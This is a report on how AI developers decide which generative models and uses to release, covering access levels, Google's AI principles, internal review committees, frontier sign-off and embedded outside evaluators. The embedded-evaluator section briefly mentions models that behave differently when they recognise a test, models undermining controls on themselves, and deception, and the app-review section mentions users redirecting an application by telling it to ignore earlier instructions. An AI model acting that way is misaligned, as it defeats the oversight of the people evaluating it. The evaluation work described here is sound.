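# How developers of generative AI decide which models and uses to release and which to withhold

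## What a release decision covers, and the four factors Google set out

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, for what, and under which conditions. This report covers generative models, which produce text, images, computer code or other material in response to a request. OpenAI drew wide attention to such choices in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. By the end of 2026, some developers were offering certain models only to users whose identity and purpose they had checked, and governments were taking part in some of the decisions.

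Unlike a firm that sells accounting software, the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, approves its product without knowing roughly what customers will do with it, because they work out the uses after they have the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of a language model that can correct grammar and translate, or write phishing messages and spam. Solaiman argues that waiting for long-term evidence is not a solution for powerful, high-risk systems, because the evidence would come too late. Researchers also disagree about who is responsible for the results. Solaiman reports that about half of researchers in language processing think professionals should bear responsibility for the misuse of a system they have made public.

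An application is a product or service that someone builds on a model for a particular use and set of users, such as an assistant that drafts a doctor's notes. It is easier to judge than the model itself because a reviewer can at least ask what it is for.

A developer with doubts about a model can keep all of it to itself, as Google did with its image generator Imagen. It can also release the model but hold back one feature or ability. When OpenAI first released GPT-3, for instance, outsiders could send the model queries but could not fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Or the developer can refuse one application or one customer and keep selling the same technology to everyone else. Withholding a whole model denies it to people with harmless purposes as well. Refusing a customer leaves those people with access, but it only works if the developer knows who the customer is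 and what the customer wants to do.

### Levels of access

How much a developer will know about how its model is used, and how much it can still change, depends on how it releases the model. An API (application programming interface) lets outside software use a model that stays on the developer's computers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

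Solaiman sorted the generative systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Gopher, a DeepMind language model | There is nothing to take back |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period | GPT-2 | Yes, until the weights go out |
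| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or chat service | Midjourney's image generator | Yes |
| Cloud-based or API | Use from the customer's own software | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | No |

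Further down the table, outsiders can study and audit a system more fully, and the few companies that can afford to build one have less control over it. Misuse also becomes harder to control, with the sharpest change between API access and downloadable weights. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can log activity, limit the number of requests and close accounts. It can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's machine, and whoever has them can remove safety controls such as content filters. Hosting does not fully protect a system, though, because some attacks require only the ability to send queries, as Solaiman notes.

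Developers decide separately whether to admit everyone or only selected users, and they can do either at the hosted, API or downloadable level. Selection works poorly for downloads, because researchers share files without the developer seeing. Limiting a model to a hosted service can also fail quickly. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

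Developers can always make a model more open later. OpenAI eventually made GPT-2 available to download, and it added an API for its image generator DALL·E 2 seven months after opening it as a hosted service. But developers cannot withdraw a model's weights once copies are in circulation, so a mistake at the lower end of the table is permanent, unlike one higher up.

The level of access also affects how well a developer can enforce its usage policy, the published rules on how people may use its models. A developer that offers a model through an API can cut off users it catches breaking the rules. It can't do this once it has released the model's weights, so the rules are then only terms that users have agreed to.

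### Project Maven and the principles of 2018

Google made one of the best-known attempts to set out in advance how a company should judge uses of its AI, following a dispute over one customer. In September 2017 it had signed an 18-month contract that let the US Department of Defense use its AI tools to analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Gizmodo revealed the work the following March. In April, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted Google to leave Maven and, according to Fortune (2018), to adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

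Google described its part in Maven as "non-offensive", according to press coverage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Employees worried that better video analysis could improve the aim of drone strikes. Both descriptions fit the same software, and the dispute was about how far a supplier has to consider the indirect consequences of what it supplies.

The signatures passed 4,000 and at least a dozen people resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 with no successor. She explained that Google would not choose Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces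 it won't renew contract* (2018), which drew on Gizmodo's reporting. Neither account suggests that a review had found fault with the project, and Google had no published test to apply.

On 7 June, Google announced seven principles and promised that they were "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The first six are general aims: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, remain accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards. In the seventh, which concerns release, Google said it would make its technology available for uses that fit the other principles, and it named four factors for evaluating likely uses.

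- *Primary purpose and use.* What is the technology for, what will people probably do with it, and how close is it to a harmful use, or how easily could someone adapt it to one?
- *Nature and uniqueness.* Is Google offering something that nobody else has, or something that is generally available?
- *Scale.* Will the use have a significant impact?
- *Nature of Google's involvement.* Is the company providing a general-purpose tool, fitting tools together for a customer, or developing a custom solution?

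An assessor using the four factors would have to consider the user's aim, the state of the market, the size of the consequences and the company's own involvement. But Google did not weight the factors or set a threshold at which any of them should stop a release, so those judgements are left to the assessor.

The harder rules came in a separate list. Google said it would not design or deploy AI in four areas:

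- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury";
- surveillance that breaks norms accepted across countries;
- anything whose purpose runs against well-established principles of human rights and international law.

Even this list left Google room for judgment. Under the entry on overall harm, Google could proceed despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risk. The entry on weapons depended on how one reads "principal purpose" and "directly". One can argue either way about whether it would have ruled out Maven, depending on whether software for reading drone video has analysis as its principal purpose and facilitates injury only indirectly. The employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology, which would have left less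 room. In the same announcement, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In a standalone version, Google's *AI Principles*, the list ends with a warning that it may evolve.

The list did have some effect. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and resigned after Google signed a new Pentagon contract in 2026.

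### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter text that had no list of excluded applications. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained why in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that governments and standards bodies had meanwhile published their own frameworks for companies. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they believed democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on national security, among other things.

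They did not mention that the list was gone. A Google spokesperson, asked about the change, pointed to the post, according to a news agency report carried by Fortune (2025).

Hassabis was more direct a few days later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that many models were now available, Chinese and Western, open and proprietary, and that much of the technology had become "commoditized". He was applying the uniqueness factor from 2018, this time as a reason to relax the list published alongside it. The reasoning holds for a general model that a buyer could easily get elsewhere. It is weaker for custom work, where the customer is paying for the supplier's skill. Hassabis also said that Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited" to do so, which is hard to reconcile with his first claim. The wide availability of other models can justify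 Google's involvement only where others could do the same work, and in those cases the democracies would lose little if Google refused.

Critics objected more to the loss of fixed limits than to the new wording. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) points out that Google now promised products that "align with" human rights without explaining how, and argues that the episode proves voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. The organisation conceded that it was unclear how closely Google had followed the old principles, but employees could at least cite them. In The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, predicted that the company would probably now deploy technology that can kill people directly. Three US senators complained in a letter (Office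 of Senator Markey, 2025) that the new language gave no guidance on which technologies Google would or would not develop.

In TIME's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis denied that anything basic had changed, saying the fundamental point had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This is half right. Google had that test in 2018, in nearly the same words, but it also had the exclusions. Turner argues that a promise to weigh each case is not a principle, because people commit to a principle beforehand so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

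Turner also quotes the best reply to this, from a book about DeepMind. Hassabis, speaking of an earlier attempt to negotiate a safety charter with Google, said that "it's not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance", since whoever writes them will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. That is a serious objection for a technology whose uses nobody can foresee. It is weaker against the 2018 list, which mostly named ends, such as injury and unlawful surveillance, that are no harder to recognise now than they were then. Not knowing the uses is also a problem for case-by-case weighing. Turner argues that Google cannot weigh benefits against harms when a contract permits any lawful use and the customer's actual uses are secret.

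The four factors are not in Google's current text, *Our AI Principles*, which has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google kept the requirement that likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. It also kept international law and human rights, but as principles that oversight and due diligence should align with, no longer as a bar. Two of the factors, uniqueness and Google's involvement, are partly reflected in a February 2025 blog post, where Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google would consider whether a piece of work needs bespoke development or relies on general-purpose, widely available technology. The post has no counterpart to the other two, scale and how easily someone could turn a tool to a harmful use.

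The revised text still applies. Google (2026) said in a progress report that it guides the company's work, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, had recorded no changes to it by 21 October 2026.

### When the factors disagree

Google's four factors remain useful to any developer, but they can support different decisions about the same request. Suppose a mountain rescue service asks a developer to adapt an image model to find lost walkers in drone footage. The purpose is good, but the same software could help someone find people to shoot. Free models already do the job nearly as well, so refusing would prevent little. The scale is small, perhaps forty searches a year. But the developer's own engineers would have to build the system, so the developer would be deeply involved. It could reduce that involvement by offering person-finding as a standard feature of its API instead,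 but it would then supply the tool to every customer, including those whose purposes it will never learn.

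## Who inside a company decides

When there are reasons both for and against release, as there are for the mountain rescue service, the result depends on who weighs them. At a large developer, an employee who is building a product or negotiating a deal usually raises the case, and specialists assess it. A committee then votes on it, or a named executive signs off. The chief executive or a committee of the board may be able to overrule that decision.

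Microsoft's staff must notify its Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use", according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, so review depends on someone on the product team noticing that a case qualifies. Under the criteria in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities (as software that sets priorities for healthcare might), cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights (as camera systems in public spaces might).

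### The review committees of 2021

In 2021 Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM and described several refusals that the companies had not made public. The companies acknowledged that five years earlier they had been launching chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards and dealing with misuse or bias in later updates. In 2017 Microsoft set up a committee to review new services from the start, and Google and IBM followed in 2018.

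| Body | Members | What came before it | A decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's "Lemonaid" | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Custom systems for individual customers | Refused to build a credit-scoring system |
| Google Cloud's "Iced Tea" | Managers, social scientists and engineers | General components for many customers | Put an existing emotion-reading service under review |
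| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | More than a dozen top executives and engineers | Questions for the whole company | Held back new emotion-reading services |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Specialists in human rights, data science, engineering and other fields | High-impact uses | Approved voice-copying software, with conditions |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board | About 20 department leaders | Client requests and emerging technologies | Refused to customise face recognition for a client |

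Of Google Cloud's two committees, Lemonaid reviewed custom requests from particular customers, while Iced Tea reviewed general components and had to imagine who might use them. *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022) gives an example of each from Andrew Moore, who then ran AI for the cloud business. Google had considered a general component that would detect whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Moore asked whether managers could use it to block a union, or a repressive government to track dissidents, and Google was wary of building it. The custom request came from a customer that wanted to estimate how stressed callers to a support centre were from their breathing and tone of voice. Google declined because the software might discriminate by race or ethnicity.

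Cases also moved between levels. Iced Tea began reviewing the emotion service, which had been on sale since 2015, after the company-wide council ruled against new emotion services. Microsoft's panel debated the voice software for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith, before approving it.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's board refused a client that wanted face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. The board concluded that manual checks would be good enough and would intrude less on privacy, since nobody would keep the photos for an AI database.

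### The credit-scoring refusal

In September 2020 a financial company approached Google Cloud with the idea that AI could judge people's creditworthiness better than other methods. Google Cloud already sold AI tools for work such as detecting abnormal transactions, and its clients included Deutsche Bank and HSBC. It expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it.

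Staff discussed the idea for weeks. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both cloud committees, told Reuters that Lemonaid voted unanimously against the project in October. The committee reasoned that the system would have to learn from past data and so might repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. It thought nobody could yet build the system without an unacceptable risk of bias, but it did not object to the customer or to lending.

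Lemonaid had already turned down three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Pizzo Frey and her counterpart in sales were eager for a broader ruling. The committee therefore adopted a policy against all financial services deals involving creditworthiness until the concerns about bias were resolved. It told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to develop credit applications someday, but research on unfair bias had to catch up first.

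A sales manager would welcome a fixed rule because it spares the sales team months of work on deals that the committee is going to refuse. But it also means that a later customer with better data or stronger safeguards no longer gets a hearing. The policy did not specify how to tell when the research had caught up, so lifting it would take another judgement of the same kind.

### What became of the committees

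The workload of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has grown. Microsoft says the team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, or related kinds of autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. These figures don't measure how often the team refuses a submission.

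A separate, larger process handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same twelve months. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Moore told Kahn in 2022 that he got angry when anyone claimed an automatic system could check for ethical problems. Microsoft has automated the sorting but left the judgement to people. A wrong answer at the start could still lead to a risky product getting too little scrutiny, and Microsoft says it has added quality controls for this reason.

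Microsoft also reviews models it did not build. According to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company reviewed every flagship model it added in 2024 to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. So even after a developer approves a model for release, the model may have to pass a second review at the company that distributes it.

A Responsible AI Council sits above the reviewers. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales. Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, which holds oversight meetings every quarter. A committee of Microsoft's board also hears regularly from the company's responsible AI leaders.

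In early 2024, according to WIRED, Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, whose founder had explained the emotion ruling to Reuters, and moved staff into its trust and safety organisation. Google's February 2025 responsible AI progress report describes reviews in which executives with relevant expertise examine test results and safeguards before deciding on a launch. It is unclear whether Lemonaid and Iced Tea survive under other names. IBM still presented its AI Ethics Board as part of its governance in 2025.

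### Who signs off a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may have no particular customer for reviewers to assess, so they ask what the model can do and whether the safeguards are strong enough. The leading developers set out who decides in safety policies built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back.

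Anthropic makes these decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version adopted in October 2024, staff wrote up the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The officer also handled staff reports that the company was breaking the policy. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became the officer in October 2024.

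Anthropic has since moved to a third version, which relies on regular public Risk Reports. The first model it assessed this way was Claude Mythos Preview, and its *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the decision. The first check came before any outsider had access. Anthropic was worried enough about what the model might do to the company's systems that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. That version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

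Anthropic then assessed the risks its policy covers and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. It still declined to offer the model to the general public, largely because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In a footnote, the company says this decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. Its executives used their discretion to be more cautious than the policy required, and they would not be obliged to do the same next time.

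Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and can reject the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, is no longer a member.

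Google DeepMind assigns these decisions to councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles, while its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from future systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The company's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires an appropriate governance body to find the case for a model's safety adequate before general release if the model has reached a critical capability level.

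At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who decide what to release also run the business. OpenAI's board committee is the clearest exception, but it oversees decisions management has already made and relies heavily on what management tells it.

### Whether an internal panel can be independent of sales

In 2021, rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make decisions with such broad consequences on their own, that an ethics committee inside a company cannot be truly independent, and that competition limits how much it can disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said a transparent and independent committee might be better than any other solution, but did not think one was realistic.

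The best evidence against them is the credit-scoring refusal, in which about 20 Google employees considered a market worth billions and voted unanimously to stay out. But the account comes from Google, which had an incentive to choose a favorable example, and nobody outside the company can compare it with the deals that Lemonaid approved. The vote shows that an internal panel can turn down revenue, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

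The companies replied that acting responsibly is in their financial interest. This is plausible where a company quickly suffers for the harm it causes, as Google did in the backlash over Project Maven. It is less plausible where the harm is hard to see. People who are refused a loan, for example, may never learn whose software scored them. Even a company that cares about its reputation may accept business it has doubts about if it expects a competitor to take it otherwise. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters that he wanted regulation because companies asked to give up profit for social goals respond by asking about their shareholders and competitors. The companies said they would welcome clear rules as long as they were flexible.

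The self-interest argument doesn't rebut the charge that the panel depends on the company. Its premise is that the panel serves the company, whose long-term interest will usually favor the right decision.

### Outside evaluators in October and November 2026

A better answer is to bring in people who do not work for the company. Developers had used outside testers for years, but often gave them only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company before release. It also argues that such testing is too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot see by questioning the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it.

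In a trial arrangement in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

On 15 October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and report their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

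METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. However, Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain predefined categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms still give METR more freedom than the older ones under which its staff reviewed another part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The older terms let Anthropic veto publication altogether, but it did not use that power or redact anything, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

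METR was studying how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own AI research, and published its first results from the deeper access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then. An internal reviewer could have reached the same view, but would have had less freedom to tell the public.

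METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which sounds broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR for much of the argument.

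OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is essential. Transluce has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

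NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that also calls for outside auditors.

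The evaluators also face pressures. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models and needs the companies to keep granting it access. METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with them had shaped the design of its early 2026 exercise. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

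Even with access and independence, reviewers would still face a problem of method. Irene Solaiman, whose levels of access appear earlier and who is now chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* and argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. On this view, heavy redaction is a scientific problem as well as a political one, because researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see.

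Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can embarrass a company that ignores them, but the company still decides what to release. They mainly examine how models behave and how well developers monitor them. If a bank asked for a credit-scoring system today, its request would go to a committee of the supplier's own employees, much as one did in 2020, and not to these evaluators.

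## Judging the likely use: how applications are reviewed

Google Cloud's committee could spend weeks on one financial company. OpenAI needed a quicker review process when it began offering GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, because it was inviting outsiders to try the model on almost any task in English. Until late 2022, its staff reviewed each app before the public could use it. The surviving forms, guidelines and replies to app builders show in some detail how they did this.

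OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. It needed the income, few outsiders could afford to run models that large, and it found later uses so hard to predict that it wanted to be able to change the terms. It said it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Other applications had to pass a "production review", in which staff asked questions like these:

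- Is this a use that OpenAI currently supports?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the builder plan to deal with misuse?
- Who are the end users?

These questions mostly expand on the first of Google's four factors, the likely use and how easily someone could adapt it to cause harm. None of them is about whether the customer could get similar text from another supplier.

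App builders could experiment on a very small scale before the review. According to Packt's *Going live*, a guide for programmers, an application counted as live once more than five people, including the builder's colleagues, received its output. Anyone who went live without approval could lose access immediately and perhaps for good.

OpenAI's Pre-Launch Review form asked applicants to describe the product in no more than five lines and to list its intended users, its safeguards and its limits on input and output length. Applicants also attached a video of up to two minutes per feature. It had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, so that reviewers could see how the product handled it. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

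In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, an app builder posting as jkane asked whether an original idea would help. An OpenAI employee answered that the review was mainly about safety, and that the team tried to give feedback with a refusal so that the builder could amend the product. OpenAI understood safety broadly. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) quotes a definition that covers physical, psychological and social harm, with distress and misinformation among the examples. Under that definition, a reviewer could turn down a legal product.

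### Why open-endedness mattered most

OpenAI said that a key factor in its approvals was whether an application's behaviour was open-ended or constrained. It considered an application open-ended if people could easily generate large amounts of customised text from any prompt (the text a user sends to the model). A reviewer learns very little by asking what such an application is for, because users can type anything and get anything back. Even a builder with a harmless purpose in mind is, in practice, reselling the whole model.

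Open-ended conversation could also cause harm that nobody intended. A reply in another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, quotes risks from OpenAI's documentation, such as a chatbot wrongly telling someone that a medical emergency needs no care, or encouraging gambling or self-harm. A bot that only discusses delivery times is much less likely to get into these subjects.

OpenAI named several constraints that could make an application safer, and so easier to approve:

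- a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it;
- restrictions on who may use the application;
- processing of the model's text before the user sees it;
- filters for harmful content;
- limits on the length of inputs and outputs;
- active monitoring of use;
- limits on the topics the application will discuss.

An app builder could limit a chatbot's topics without altering the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a chatbot that answers only mathematical questions. The application inserts the user's question into a template containing a few sample exchanges. Two of them answer mathematical questions, and another politely refuses a question about a US presidential election. The model continues the pattern, so it should refuse other off-topic questions. OpenAI's documentation suggested that such a chatbot would probably be acceptable, but that the company wanted to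 avoid open-ended ones.

The limit works only when the model follows the pattern. In its current *Safety best practices*, OpenAI advises builders to test whether a user can redirect an application by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. A reviewer who watched a two-minute video in 2021 would have seen only the attempts the builder chose to record.

### Three categories of use

OpenAI published guidelines so that builders could guess the result before they applied. The guidelines sorted uses into those OpenAI almost always approved, those it judged case by case, and those it did not allow.

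Shevlane gives extracting keywords from a passage as an example of a use that is almost always approved. The output comes from text the user already has, and there is little anyone could do with it that they couldn't do before.

OpenAI judged some uses case by case. It sometimes approved tools that summarise text if they used its content filter and accepted no more than a paragraph, defined as 150 tokens, according to a guideline quoted in *Confused with the use case guideline*. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes. Builders noted in *Safety guidance* that bots for general friendship were possible but had to meet a very high standard, while flirtatious or romantic ones were not allowed.

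Disallowed uses included spam and applications that led users to think a person was replying. *Content Completer requirements library* quotes a guideline that also disallowed tools that wrote more than about two sentences, or 30 tokens, on a topic of the user's choosing.

The boundaries moved over time, as the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that tools that generated tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed, and two weeks later it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case uses. Shevlane, however, puts social media posts in the case-by-case category. Both could be right if OpenAI barred tools that wrote posts from scratch but considered tools that helped with posts in other ways, but the changelog entry is too short to confirm this.

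### Two applications under review

Suppose that in mid-2021 a small internet provider wants a help-desk bot. It has written 200 approved answers, and the model would pick the one that fits a customer's question. A second company wants to sell a tool that writes social media posts. The user would enter a topic, a tone and the number of posts, and the tool would write them, ready to paste.

| Question | Help-desk bot | Post generator |
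|---|---|---|
| Is the use supported? | Yes | No, under the clarification of February 2021 |
| How open-ended is it? | Customers can type anything but only get one of 200 stored answers | Users choose the subject, the style and the quantity |
| How risky is it? | A customer may get the wrong instructions for resetting a router | A user may advertise a bakery or spread a rumour about a vaccine |
| How will the builder handle misuse? | There is little to misuse, and staff take the questions that the file does not cover | Logins, filters and daily limits would help, but would not show whether a claim is true |
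| Who are the end users? | The provider's own customers | Anyone who pays, though the people at risk are the readers |

The help-desk bot should pass easily. Tingiris's *Exploring GPT-3* shows how to build a similar program, which answers only from a file of supplied answers. According to the book, the program was "Almost-always approvable" under OpenAI's guidelines, though OpenAI could still reject it. OpenAI still recommends the design, saying that it can be safer to send a customer to the best existing support article than to have the model write a reply. The provider would lose some of that safety if it later let the model reword the answers, because the model could then get them wrong.

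The post generator fails the first question, and the other questions show why OpenAI might have wanted a flat rule. Customers can use the same form to produce a vaccine rumour or a bakery's advertisement, and they can look alike to the company selling the tool. The company can therefore describe its users honestly without knowing which of them will do harm.

An applicant could redesign the product to edit posts that users have already written. In the thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, one participant thought such a tool would respect the intent of the rules because users had to supply the original text. That requirement would slow down someone who wanted hundreds of different posts, but it would hardly hinder someone who wanted to polish a single false claim.

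AI21 Labs, another company that sold access to language models, instead restricted automatic posting. AI21 Studio's *Usage Guidelines* let customers build a customer-service bot, but allowed a Twitter bot only if a person checked each tweet before it went out. Customers could not automatically post generated text to any public site where more than 100 people might see it. Human review makes a person answerable for each post and catches the model's mistakes, but it does little to stop a disinformation campaign when the reviewer is running it.

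### What OpenAI learned by March 2022

OpenAI designed its guidelines and detection tools around harms that it and outside researchers expected, above all disinformation. After almost two years of running the API, it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse often took other forms. It had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including some it had not anticipated and others it had not expected to be so common. Its examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

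The post does not break those cases down by type, and OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected. A competent influence operation would try to look like ordinary marketing, so it might be missing from the count. The finding is good evidence that the company had overlooked some common kinds of abuse, but much weaker evidence that disinformation was rare.

OpenAI also tested its limits on the length of text that applications could generate. It had set these limits because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It ran a pilot of longer writing with a small number of customers and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe that short content that amplifies a misleading message could be the greater risk.

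If that is right, a 30-token limit restricted the wrong uses. It hindered people drafting essays but still allowed social media comments, for which two sentences are enough. The ban on tweet generators seems better targeted, since it covered the short content that OpenAI later worried about. But the pilot was small, and OpenAI may have picked customers it already trusted, whose users might have behaved well under any limit.

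OpenAI also admits in the post that it took longer to address some misuse where it had no clear policy. When staff noticed something odd through monitoring, they still had to decide whether it was allowed.

### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI relaxed the procedure in steps. It ended the waiting list for the API in November 2021 but continued to review applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). In January 2022 it simplified its guidelines for tools that write articles and advertising copy, and in March it reorganised the process under the name "App Review".

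In June 2022, OpenAI's recommendations to others still included approval before launch as one possible way to enforce usage rules, along with rate limits, content filters and monitoring. It published them in *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement with AI21 Labs and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

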